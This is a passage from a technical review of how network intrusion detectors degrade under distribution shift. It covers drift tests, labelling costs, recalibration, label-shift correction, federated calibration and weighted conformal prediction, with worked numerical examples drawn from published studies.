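The inductive version never triggered retraining in two of the three settings, yet its F1 matched or exceeded that of the versions that did. The number of updates also had little effect when *FADES* varied the chunk size. For the detector trained on UNSW-NB15, F1 stayed between 0.986 and 0.990 whether the system updated itself twice or 1,296 times. These results do not show that detecting drift improved the detector. The scores are also much higher than in most transfers between datasets, perhaps because floods are easy to recognise.

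The repeated runs weaken the result for CSE-CIC-IDS2018. *FADES* describes the variation between runs as small, but a standard deviation of 0.249 is large for an average F1 of 0.778. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, at least one run must have scored about 0.5 or lower. Average accuracy was still 99.4% in this setting.

*FADES* also found that, across 53,947 chunks, the system retrained after 2.30% of those without attacks and 1.59% of those with attacks, so attack traffic alone does not explain the alarms. But 2.30% is not a false-alarm rate, because a chunk without attacks may contain real drift in benign traffic. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to run the system on traffic known to be stable. The figures also don't show how quickly the system noticed HULK, and Barrett and colleagues leave time to detection for future work.

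*FADES* compared these methods with CADE, a neural network that learns a compressed representation of each class and flags flows far from all of them. None of three CADE configurations finished processing the laboratory stream within seven days, whereas the approximate conformal version finished in less than 14 minutes. The lightest CADE configuration had retrained 1,016 times by the seven-day limit. The comparison shows that retraining CADE after every alarm is slow, but not which method detects drift better.

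### A bet against exchangeability

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, even when each check is reliable. If an operator runs an independent test every day with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 51%. Conformal test martingales limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

The method works like a bet that new flows will look unusual:

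1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. Rank each new flow's conformal score among all scores so far to obtain a p-value. With random tie-breaking, p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the flows are exchangeable.
3. Multiply the capital by 2.8 if the p-value is at most 0.1, and by 0.8 otherwise.
4. Raise an alarm if the capital reaches 100.

Without a shift, the bet wins on one flow in ten on average. The expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the bets are fair and the capital can never go below zero, the chance that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%. The false-alarm probability is therefore at most 1%, however long monitoring lasts.

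If half the flows after a shift have p-values of 0.1 or less, one win and one loss multiply the capital by 2.8 × 0.8 = 2.24, so the capital typically grows from 1 to 100 within about 12 flows. If the shift comes after 100 normal flows, the capital will usually have shrunk far below 1, and detection takes about 36 flows from the shift. Restarting the bet regularly shortens the delay, but the limit on false alarms then no longer holds over the whole period.

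Vovk and colleagues proposed retraining a model once such a test rejects the assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object that the result depends heavily on the choice of conformal score and that the test may raise an alarm over a harmless change. This objection is stronger for network traffic. Backups run at night and a single port scan produces thousands of similar flows in a row, so the traffic is not exchangeable even when the detector works as well as before.

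### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal accuracy

Estimating accuracy from unlabelled target data requires an assumption about the shift, as Garg and colleagues pointed out in 2022. Suppose an operator has a million unlabelled flows, with the detector's predicted label and confidence score for each. The operator would see the same data whether every prediction was right or every prediction was wrong, so any method that uses only this data must give the same accuracy estimate in both cases.

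One such assumption is that only the class frequencies have changed. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign flows. If a share a of the flows are attacks, it flags

0.95 × a + 0.01 × (1 − a)

If the detector flags 4.76% of flows on the target network, then a = 4%, and its accuracy should be 98.8%. The operator needs no target labels for this estimate.

A new kind of attack can make the accuracy estimate badly wrong. Suppose 4% of flows are familiar attacks and another 4% are new attacks that the detector flags no more often than benign traffic. The detector still flags 4.76% of all flows, so its estimated accuracy is still 98.8%. But its real accuracy is 94.9%, and it catches only 48% of attacks instead of 95%.

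Another approach assumes that each feature vector keeps the same probability of being an attack. The operator can then estimate accuracy on the target network by giving more weight to source errors on flows that are common there. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that statistical guarantees for weighted training usually become useless when the target contains inputs that the source did not cover. Accuracy estimates have the same problem, because there are no source errors to weight for those inputs.

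### Tracking the error rate with labels

With some target labels, an operator can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas distinguish harmful shifts, which raise the model's average loss by more than a chosen tolerance, from benign ones. The loss can be the Brier score, or simply 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The loss must have a maximum, because otherwise a few extreme values could make the true average arbitrarily different from the observed one.

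Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance and a maximum false-alarm probability, such as 5%.
2. Measure the average loss on labelled source data and add a margin for sampling error. This upper bound may be too low with a probability of at most 2.5%.
3. After each new target label, update the average target loss and subtract another margin. This lower bound must hold at every step, with a total failure probability of at most 2.5%.
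4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound for the target exceeds the upper bound for the source plus the tolerance.

If the shift is benign, a false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds fails. The probability of this is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%, even if the operator checks after every label and never stops.

Suppose a detector had an error rate of 2% on 10,000 source flows, and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points. A standard margin, Hoeffding's inequality, adds 1.4 points to the source estimate, so the alarm line is at 8.4%. For the target, a simple way to cover every future check is to use the margin

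√(ln(t(t + 1) / 0.025) / (2t))

after t labels. The table shows roughly how many labels the operator then needs if the observed target error rate stays constant.

| Target error rate | Labels before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 23% | 360 |
| 15% | 2,200 |
| 10% | 47,000 |

Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter margins that account for how much the losses vary, so their method can raise the alarm earlier. But a smaller increase in loss still takes longer to detect. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, derive the same pattern for a related method, whose expected delay depends inversely on how much the shift increases the loss.

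A late change is harder to detect because the test uses the average loss since monitoring began. If the detector had an error rate of 2% on its first 100,000 labelled flows and 23% afterwards, the overall average would take another 43,000 labels to reach the 8.4% threshold, even with no margin on the target estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of them does. This detects recent changes faster, but the operator can limit only how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

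The procedure works with labels that arrive late or in batches. It allows the target distribution to keep changing, but it assumes that the observations are independent. Thousands of flows from the same scan are not independent, because the detector will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong. Labelling flows drawn at random over a longer period reduces this problem.

### The cost of finding missed attacks

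Overall accuracy can hide missed attacks, so an operator also needs labels for flows that the detector passed as benign. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of these flows is an attack. The probability that n randomly chosen flows include no attack is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one,

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The operator therefore needs about 3,000 labels. At five minutes each, labeling takes 250 hours and will often find one to five attacks. Estimating the miss rate to within about 20% would require finding nearly 100 missed attacks, which means labeling almost 100,000 flows. Even if all 3,000 flows are benign, the miss rate could be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 attacks per million flows passed.

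Labeling the least confident "benign" predictions first can reduce the number of labels needed to find a missed attack. Suppose the least confident 1% contain half of the missed attacks, and about 5% of the flows in this group are attacks. Labeling 59 of them at random then gives a 95% chance of finding one. The other half are spread over the remaining 99% of flows, where the same chance requires about 5,900 labels. If the detector classifies new attacks as benign with high confidence, most of them will be in this larger group.

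Analysts usually label flows that raised alerts and rarely label a random sample, so their labels can show how many alerts are false but not how many attacks the detector missed. Suppose a detector flags 1% of benign traffic on a network with a million flows a day. If there are 1,000 attacks and it catches 950, about 8.7% of its alerts are true. A month later, only 4.8% are true. The detector may now be catching only 500 of 1,000 attacks, or it may still be catching 95% of attacks, whose number has fallen to 526. Both cases produce almost the same number of true and false alerts, so the share of true alerts can't distinguish them.

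The operator needs a random sample of passed flows to distinguish the two. If analysts label every alert and one in 1,000 passed flows, each missed attack in the sample represents about 1,000 missed attacks overall. This estimate is unbiased but imprecise, because one more attack in the sample raises it by 1,000.

Labels also arrive late. Analysts may confirm an intrusion weeks after it began, and a monitor that depends on their verdicts will be at least as late. If analysts resolve obvious cases first, the early labels will make the detector look better than it is. Retraining on such labels is risky because missed attacks that nobody investigated may enter the training data as benign traffic.

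### When calibration error falls because a model stops answering

ECE also needs labels, and even with them it can mislead if the model answers only some of the time. Argüello Ron and colleagues found an extreme case in a model that marks objects and terrain in images. Its ECE fell from 0.448 in simulation to 0.035 on real photographs, which looks like a large improvement.

The model labelled 6.0% of pixels in simulation but only 1.0% in the photographs. ECE covered only labelled pixels whose true class was one of three terrain types, so it excluded the 99% of pixels in the photographs that the model left unlabelled. Of the labels in the photographs that ECE did cover, 98.5% were correct.

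An intrusion detector that sends uncertain flows to analysts could appear better calibrated on a new network while handling far fewer flows itself. Suppose it used to classify 900 of every 1,000 flows automatically, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 90%. On the new network, it classifies only 50 of every 1,000, with an average confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 98%. The gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 5 percentage points to 1, while the analysts' workload rises from 100 flows to 950. Reporting ECE together with the share of flows classified automatically would reveal that this share fell from 90% to 5%.

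### Telling which repair would help

Knowing that a detector has become worse does not show how to fix it. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* moved a random forest from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to traffic from two separate recording days in CIC-DDoS2019. By most measures, it failed in the same way on both:

| Measure | First recording day | Second recording day |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.93 | 0.91 |
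| MCC | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Macro-AUPRC | about 0.54 | about 0.87 |

The detector labelled almost everything benign on both days, but its ranking quality, measured by macro-AUPRC, was close to chance on the first day and high on the second. On the second day, the detector could still separate much of the attack traffic from benign flows. The fault was mainly a misplaced threshold, which adjusting the scores could fix. On the first day, the order of the scores carried little information, so the detector needed retraining.

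An operator needs labels for both classes to measure this difference. The preprint did not analyse the two days separately, so its feature comparison could not have revealed the difference. Even separate drift statistics for each day would show only how far the features had moved, not whether the detector's scores still ranked attacks above benign traffic.

A change in feature extraction is easier to diagnose and requires no labels. The operator can run the old and new software on the same packet recording and compare the resulting flow records. If they differ, the software or its settings are at least part of the problem.

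## What recalibration repairs and what it leaves broken

Recalibration changes a detector's scores without changing the detector itself. If the function that maps old scores to new ones is strictly increasing, the flows stay in the same order. For example, if the function maps 0.3 to 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 on the new scores flags exactly the same flows as a threshold of 0.3 on the old ones. Such a function therefore adds no combination of recall and false alarms that wasn't already available by changing the threshold on the old scores. Measures that depend only on the order of the scores, such as AUPRC, also stay the same.

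Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the order of the scores. Isotonic regression can give different scores the same value, but it never reverses their order.

### How recalibration can change the label

With two labels, recalibration changes a flow's label only by moving its score across the threshold. With three or more, separate functions for each class can also change which class comes out on top. In this invented example, every function is strictly increasing:

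| | Normal | Remote-to-Local | Scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| After a separate function for each class | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| After rescaling to add up to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The label changes from normal to Remote-to-Local because one function lowers the normal probability and another raises the attack probability. The rescaling can also reorder flows within one class. If two flows have adjusted Remote-to-Local values of 0.50 and 0.45, but their values for all classes sum to 1.25 and 0.90, dividing by those sums gives final probabilities of 0.40 and 0.50.

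Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, and Roschewitz and colleagues list one form of isotonic regression that also always preserves it. Such methods cannot fix the error when a detector labels an attack benign.

### Source labels fail where target labels help

Alalawi fitted one set of calibrators on familiar data from the training file. A second set used 5,636 labelled records, a quarter of the official NSL-KDD test file, and Alalawi evaluated it on the remaining three quarters. The UNSW-NB15 experiment used the same design. The table shows ECE on the official test files.

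| Benchmark | Model | No recalibration | Temperature scaling, source labels | Isotonic regression, target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Logistic regression | 0.209 | 0.211 | 0.058 |
| NSL-KDD | Random forest | 0.170 | 0.205 | 0.064 |
| NSL-KDD | XGBoost | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Logistic regression | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
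| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.009 |

Temperature scaling with source labels increased the error in all six cases. XGBoost was already almost perfectly calibrated on familiar NSL-KDD data, so the calibrator had little to correct. The random forest was slightly underconfident on familiar data, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence, which needed to be lowered for the new traffic.

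Source-fitted isotonic regression also substantially reduced the area under the ROC curve for the random forest and XGBoost on NSL-KDD, probably because it created ties. When a detector separates its source classes almost perfectly, the fitted function is mostly flat, at 0 or 1. Shifted flows whose original scores fall on the same flat stretch receive the same recalibrated score, even if the original scores had ranked them usefully.

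Target labels made a large difference, but the choice of method still mattered. Temperature scaling on the target sample reduced ECE on NSL-KDD by only a third to a half. XGBoost gave normal traffic too much probability and Remote-to-Local attacks too little, and a single temperature cannot move probability from one particular class to another. Isotonic regression, with a function for each class, could:

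| Class | Recall before | Recall after | Class ECE before | Class ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.203 | 0.031 |
| Denial of service | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| Scanning | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| Remote-to-Local | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.116 | 0.043 |
| User-to-Root | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

After recalibration, XGBoost's macro-F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.681, and its Brier score fell from 0.419 to 0.212. Recalibration improved classification because the detector had evidently already given many Remote-to-Local attacks a higher probability for that class than it gave other flows, though one too low for it to predict the class.

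As recall increased, the share of normal flows that the detector labeled as attacks also rose, from about 3% to 5%, which would mean roughly 20,000 more false alerts per million normal flows. The detector still mislabeled almost half of the Remote-to-Local attacks.

The test favours recalibration in one respect, because Alalawi divided the official test file at random and the labelled sample therefore contains flows from the same attacks as the evaluation data. The results apply to a network where analysts have already identified examples of the new attacks, not to the first day of an attack that nobody has labelled.

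### How many labels are enough

A quarter of a test file is a generous sample, so Alalawi repeated the XGBoost experiment with smaller samples, drawing 30 of each size.

| Labelled target flows | ECE | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.545 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.639 |
| 250 | 0.037 | 0.654 |
| 500 | 0.035 | 0.669 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.668 |
| 5,000 | 0.040 | 0.677 |

One hundred labels removed about three quarters of the calibration error. Every sample of this size contained 43 normal flows, 33 denial-of-service attacks, 11 scans and 13 Remote-to-Local attacks, but no User-to-Root attacks. Each included only 4 to 8 of the 17 attack types that appear in the test file but not the training file. The low ECE therefore reflects the common classes. Even with the full labelled sample, User-to-Root recall varied so much between the three runs (0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.17) that it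 is unclear whether it improved.

An operator would find it hard to collect such a sample. Alalawi kept the class proportions of the test file, in which 57% of flows are attacks. If one flow in 1,000 is an attack, a random sample of 100 flows would probably contain none. Labeling only the flows that triggered alerts would leave out the attacks the detector missed, which matter most for recalibration.

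### Why the Fuzzers attacks stayed hidden

Recalibrating on labelled target data does not always restore recall. Alalawi tested a binary detector trained without the Fuzzers attack family, and its recall on that family was 0.40. After Alalawi recalibrated the detector on a target sample that included Fuzzers, its recall on them at the default threshold fell to 0.34.

A fall like this can occur when the recalibration works as intended. Suppose 100 flows share a score of 0.55, and 30 of them are Fuzzers and 70 are benign. The detector flags all 100. Recalibration lowers their score to 0.30, the correct attack probability for the group, and the detector then labels all 100 benign, including the 30 attacks. Recalibration can't separate the attacks from the benign flows here, because any function of the score gives the same result for flows with the same score.

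A calibrated probability of 0.30 can still be useful. An operator who considers a missed attack ten times as bad as a false alarm would flag the whole group, because 0.30 is above the threshold of 1/11, and would accept 70 false alarms to catch 30 attacks. Separating the attacks from the benign flows would require different features or a retrained model.

### Confidence repaired, detection only partly

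*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* tested recalibration on a harder transfer, moving a random forest from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to the two recording days of CIC-DDoS2019. The author fitted Platt scaling to the earliest 1%, 5% or 10% of each day's flows, with their labels, and tested the detector on later flows. This split is closer to practice than a random one because an operator can only label traffic that has already arrived.

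| Recording day | Labelled share | ECE | MCC | Macro-AUPRC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0.93 | −0.04 | 0.55 | 0.6% |
| First | 1% | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 3.7% |
| First | 5% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 14.7% |
| First | 10% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 18.6% |
| Second | None | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.87 | 0.8% |
| Second | 1% | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 17.7% |
| Second | 5% | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 26.8% |
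| Second | 10% | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 26.8% |

ECE fell sharply on both days. MCC never rose above 0.26 on the first day but reached 0.71 on the second. The two measures were also best at different sample sizes. On the second day, MCC was highest with the 1% sample, but ECE was still 0.22 at that size.

The preprint attributes the difference to the gap in macro-AUPRC, which recalibration hardly changed on either day. This explanation fits the ranking argument, but it is based on two recording days, and the author did not test it separately.

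However, macro-AUPRC makes the first day look worse than it was for finding attacks. With the 10% sample, the published figures imply that the first-day detector caught about 83% of attacks and correctly passed 81% of benign flows, so its scores were clearly not random. But only about 2% of the test flows were benign, so around nine in ten of the flows it labelled benign were attacks. Macro-AUPRC gives the rare benign class half the weight, and MCC is also sensitive to these mislabelled flows. On the second day, the detector caught about 98% of attacks and passed 73% of benign flows, and roughly 70% of its benign labels were correct. If both days had contained equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, the same rates would give MCCs of about 0.64 and 0.74, a much smaller gap.

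Neither detector would suit an ordinary network, where most traffic is benign. The one with the better MCC flagged 27% of benign flows, and the other flagged 19%.

Low ECE was also easy to achieve on these data, since giving every first-day flow an attack probability of 0.98 would bring ECE close to zero. An operator who monitored only calibration would see it recover on both days but could not tell how well the detector separated the classes.

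The labelled samples were also large. One per cent of the flows is about 21,000 on the first recording day and 12,000 on the second. At five minutes per label, even the smaller sample would take almost 1,000 hours of analyst time, unless analysts could label whole attacks at once.

Prediction sets have a similar limit. In Li's tests on manipulated traffic, suitable calibration data restored coverage, but the sets' usefulness depended on how the model ranked the labels. On HIKARI-2021, the true label usually stayed near the top, and most sets held about one label. On RT-IoT2022 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the true label often ranked lower, so the sets had to grow to include it.

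### Moving the threshold instead

For a single yes-or-no decision, an operator can use the same target labels to tune the threshold on the original scores instead of recalibrating. Alalawi compared the two methods on the NSL-KDD test file at three cost ratios r, where a missed attack costs as much as r false alarms. The cost-based threshold is 1/(1 + r), and costs are per flow, in units of one false alarm.

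| Model | r | Original scores, cost-based threshold | Original scores, tuned threshold | Recalibrated scores, cost-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| XGBoost | 10 | 1.65 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| XGBoost | 20 | 3.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Random forest | 5 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Random forest | 10 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Random forest | 20 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

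Tuning the threshold matched recalibration for XGBoost and beat it for the random forest, especially when misses were weighted heavily. When a miss counted 20 times as much as a false alarm, the recalibrated forest had a cost of 0.35 per flow, not much better than the 0.43 from flagging everything. The cost-based threshold at that ratio is about 0.05, so small errors in the lowest probabilities matter a great deal. Isotonic regression minimises squared error across all scores, whereas tuning directly selects the threshold with the lowest cost.

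On UNSW-NB15, where calibration had degraded less, all the differences were small. Even where a tuned threshold does no worse than recalibration, recalibration can improve the choice between attack types, as it did for Remote-to-Local attacks.

### Correcting class frequencies without labels

If attacks and benign flows each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed, the operator can recalibrate without labels from the new network. The odds formula corrects every score using the share of flows on that network that are attacks, which two methods estimate from unlabelled flows.

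Suppose a detector is trained on source data with equal numbers of attacks and benign flows. It gives 80% of attacks and 20% of benign flows a score of 0.8, and all other flows a score of 0.2. These scores are calibrated on the source data. On the target network, 26% of flows have a score of 0.8.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the detector's error rates on source data. If the target share of attacks is a, then

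0.8 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a) = 0.26

so a = 10%. With more classes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each predicted label. The method does not need calibrated scores, but it does need a detector that treats the classes differently. If recall equalled the false-positive rate, every value of a would predict the same share of flagged flows.

Saerens and colleagues' procedure uses the scores themselves:

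1. Start with the source share of attacks, here 50%.
2. Correct every target score with the odds formula, using the current estimate of the share.
3. Average the corrected scores to obtain a new estimate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops changing.

In the example, the estimate falls from 50% to 36%, 27% and 22%, and eventually settles at 10%. The correction then lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.31 and a score of 0.2 to 0.03. This procedure treats each score as a true probability, so it relies on good calibration on the source data.

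Both methods fail if the flows within a class have changed. Suppose a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on source data, but unfamiliar benign software raises that rate to 2% on the target network. If 0.1% of flows are attacks, the detector flags about 2.1% of the traffic. Lipton and colleagues' equation still uses the 1% rate, so the extra false positives raise its estimate of the attack share to 1.2%, about twelve times the true share.

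The method would err even more on the transfer to CIC-DDoS2019. The random forest labelled almost every flow benign, so the equation would estimate the share of attacks as close to zero, when the true share was about 97%. The correction would then lower the attack scores further.

New attack types that the detector passes as benign also make the estimated share too low.

### Calibrating across several networks

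Organisations with few labels of their own could pool what they know. In 2025, Talpini, Civiero and colleagues, in *A Federated Approach to Enhance Calibration of Distributed ML-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, proposed a way to do this without sharing traffic. In federated learning, several participants train one model together while their data stay with them. The procedure applies the same idea to Platt scaling:

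1. A central server sends every participant the current slope and offset for each class.
2. Each participant adjusts these numbers on its own labelled flows and returns them.
3. The server averages the returned numbers, giving more weight to participants with more flows.
4. The participants repeat the process, for 20 rounds in the experiments.

With ten classes, each participant sends only 20 numbers per round. The researchers tested this on the NetFlow version of TON_IoT, using an XGBoost detector that the participants had also trained jointly. They split the dataset among ten simulated participants, with attack mixes that ranged from fairly similar to very different, and repeated each test 20 times.

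The shared calibrator had a much lower ECE than the unadjusted detector and came close to a calibrator fitted on the pooled data. It also did better than the calibrators participants fitted on their own, particularly when their attack mixes differed. Accuracy and F1 changed little. Rare classes such as ransomware remained poorly calibrated with every method.

Talpini and colleagues attribute the weaker local results to local data that do not represent the whole population. Such data are a drawback if a participant will later face attacks that others have already seen. But if each participant's traffic stays different, a shared calibrator can be wrong for everyone. Suppose 90% of flows scored 0.8 are attacks on one network and 50% on another of equal size. The shared calibrator assigns 0.7 to these flows, which is too low for the first network and too high for the second. The experiment cannot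 show how common this is, because all ten participants held parts of the same laboratory dataset. It also did not test the calibrator on an outside network that had supplied no labels.

*CALIBURN* (Youssef, 2026) uses datasets from different networks but fits a separate calibrator to each, so it does not show that calibration transfers either. Early versions reported that isotonic regression reduced the Brier score by 30% to 63% on three datasets. After an audit found that the code did not use the scoring rule the paper described, Youssef replaced these versions with a retitled one, withdrew the results on one dataset, and stopped reporting calibration figures. Alalawi's related-work section still mentions the earlier Brier score reductions, but they are no longer usable evidence.

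The revised study contains an example of a fault that recalibration cannot repair. Youssef's detector takes the larger of two signals as its score. On one test portion of CICIDS2017, the first signal had an AUROC of 0.83. The second had an AUROC of 0.28, so it usually ranked attacks below benign traffic, yet it determined the score for 58% of flows. The combined score had an AUROC of only 0.53. A strictly increasing recalibration would leave that AUROC unchanged, while deleting the second signal would raise it to 0.83.

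Youssef also found that pooling several recordings from LITNET-2020, a dataset from a real academic network, gave a result that matched none of the individual recordings' results. A shared calibrator likewise needs to be checked on each participant's network separately, because its average error across participants can look low even if it is badly wrong on every network.

### Recalibrating or retraining

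*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* recommends retraining as the default response to drift because recalibration did not reliably restore detection, but the paper does not test retraining. Barrett and colleagues retrain and recalibrate their streaming detector together, so their results do not separate the two effects. None of these studies compares recalibration with retraining on the same target labels.

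In Alalawi's results on Fuzzers, the detector caught 34% of these attacks after recalibration with labelled examples, but 90% when its training data had included the family. Training used far more data than recalibration, so the comparison isn't equal. It still fits the ranking argument, because retraining can learn new distinctions between flows, whereas recalibration can only reinterpret the old model's scores.

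Retraining usually needs more labels than recalibration. Alalawi's isotonic calibrators removed most of the aggregate error with 100 labeled target flows, whereas Hakim and colleagues' retrained decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805. These experiments used different datasets and measured different things, so they do not establish how many more labels retraining needs. They do suggest that an operator with a few hundred labels should try recalibration or a new threshold before retraining.

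The operator can also use the labels to choose a repair. Lowering the threshold step by step on a labelled sample lets the operator see every combination of recall and false alarms possible with the existing scores. If one is acceptable, the operator can set the threshold there, and recalibration can make the probabilities usable as well. If catching 90% of attacks always means flagging a quarter of benign traffic, adjusting a single attack score will not help, and the detector needs new features or retraining. With several attack types, the operator should also test class-by-class recalibration, since it can change the predicted classes in ways that one threshold cannot.

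A retrained model needs to be calibrated again. It produces new scores, so the old calibration function and alert thresholds no longer apply. The operator has to keep some labelled flows out of training to refit both. With 1,000 labelled flows, for example, 800 might go into training and 200 into calibration, which may leave no calibration examples of a rare attack.

A calibration adjustment that helps on shifted data can worsen calibration on the original data, as it often did for Roschewitz and colleagues' image classifiers. An operator with several networks can avoid this trade-off by keeping one model and fitting a separate calibration function for each network, provided each has enough labels of its own.

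## Prediction sets designed for shifted data

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that calibration flows and new flows are exchangeable, and moving to another network breaks that assumption. In Li's cross-dataset test, the prediction sets never contained the true label. Some newer methods replace exchangeability with an assumption about how the traffic has changed. Others make no such assumption but need labels from the new network or offer a weaker guarantee.

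### Weighting the calibration flows

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that only the mix of flows has changed, so a flow with given features is as likely to be an attack as before. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration flow a weight equal to the density ratio, which measures how much more common such flows are on the target network:

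w(x) = P_t(x) / P_s(x)

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Suppose large uploads should count four times as much as other flows, and the operator has nine calibration flows, of which the last two are large uploads:

| Conformal score | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
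| Running total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 15 |

With an error budget of 20%, the ordinary method uses the eighth score, 0.30, as its threshold. The weighted method adds the new flow's own weight to the total and uses the lowest score at which the running total of weights reaches 80% of that sum. If the new flow has weight 1, the sum is 16 and the running total must reach 12.8, so the threshold is 0.60. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.40 instead of 0.70. If the new flow is a large upload, the sum is 19 and the running total must reach 15.2. The calibration weights add up to only 15, so no calibration score is high enough and the set includes every label.

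If the weights are correct, coverage on the target network is at least 1 − α, however poor the detector is. The guarantee also requires overlap, which means that any kind of flow that occurs on the target network must be possible on the source network. Otherwise, no weighting of the calibration flows can represent it. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar method for changed class frequencies, in which the weights depend on labels instead of features.

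Operators rarely know the density ratio, but they can estimate it from unlabelled flows by training a classifier to distinguish source traffic from target traffic. If the classifier gives a flow a probability p of coming from the target, the flow's weight is p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, predicting a range for the sound level instead of a set of labels. They created a shift by sampling some kinds of measurement more often. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% ranges covered the true value 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The test was favourable because the data had only five features and the artificial shift satisfied the assumption exactly.

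Uneven weights make the threshold less stable. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The nine flows above have an effective sample size of about 5.8. If one of 300 flows has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only 1.7, so the threshold depends almost entirely on that flow.

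### A test on randomly disturbed traffic

Li compared weighting with another repair in the study of manipulated traffic, a single-author preprint based on laboratory datasets. Li fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B separately on each dataset. To manipulate the test flows, Li added random noise to some features, then adjusted related values so that, for example, totals and averages still agreed. The target was 95% coverage. Each test used 300 calibration flows and 300 test flows, and Li repeated it with three random samples.

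The table shows coverage when Li calibrated on clean flows, on weighted clean flows, or on flows with the same kind of random noise as the test flows.

| Dataset | Clean calibration | Weighted calibration | Matched calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

Weighting did not reach the target coverage on any dataset and made no difference on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Its coverage also varied widely between samples. With stronger noise on RT-IoT2022, coverage in the three samples was 0.16, 0.73 and 0.64.

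Li attributes these failures to poor overlap. If a classifier can almost perfectly separate clean flows from disturbed ones, a few calibration flows get nearly all the weight. This could explain the instability on RT-IoT2022, but poor overlap alone should not produce low coverage. In Tibshirani and colleagues' method, a new flow unlike the calibration data gets a very large weight itself, so its prediction set tends to include every label.

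The noise probably also violated the method's main assumption, that the same features indicate the same probability of attack before and after the shift. Suppose that, in clean traffic, flows with a feature value of 10 are benign and those with a value of 12 are attacks. If random noise moves some benign flows from 10 to 12, a value of 12 indicates a lower probability of attack than before, and even a perfectly estimated density ratio cannot correct for that change.

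Matched calibration works because the same random process produces the calibration and test flows, which makes them exchangeable. It needs no labels from the target network if the operator can reproduce the change. When the change is new flow-extraction software, the operator can run that software on old labelled packet recordings. Nobody can reproduce an unfamiliar network's traffic this way, so matching it requires labelling some of its flows.

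### Why poor ranking leads to large sets

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, matched calibration reached 95% coverage, but its prediction sets averaged 4.2 of the five possible labels, which gives an analyst very little information. The next table shows how often the true label was among the model's most probable labels for disturbed flows.

| Dataset | First | Top two | Top three | Top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
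| HIKARI-2021 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 32% | 59% | 87% | 92% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 15% | 52% | 77% | 92% |

If the true label has only the fourth-highest predicted probability, a set with a single threshold must also include three wrong labels to include it. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the top four labels contained the true one for only 92% of flows, so 95% coverage required all five labels for some flows.

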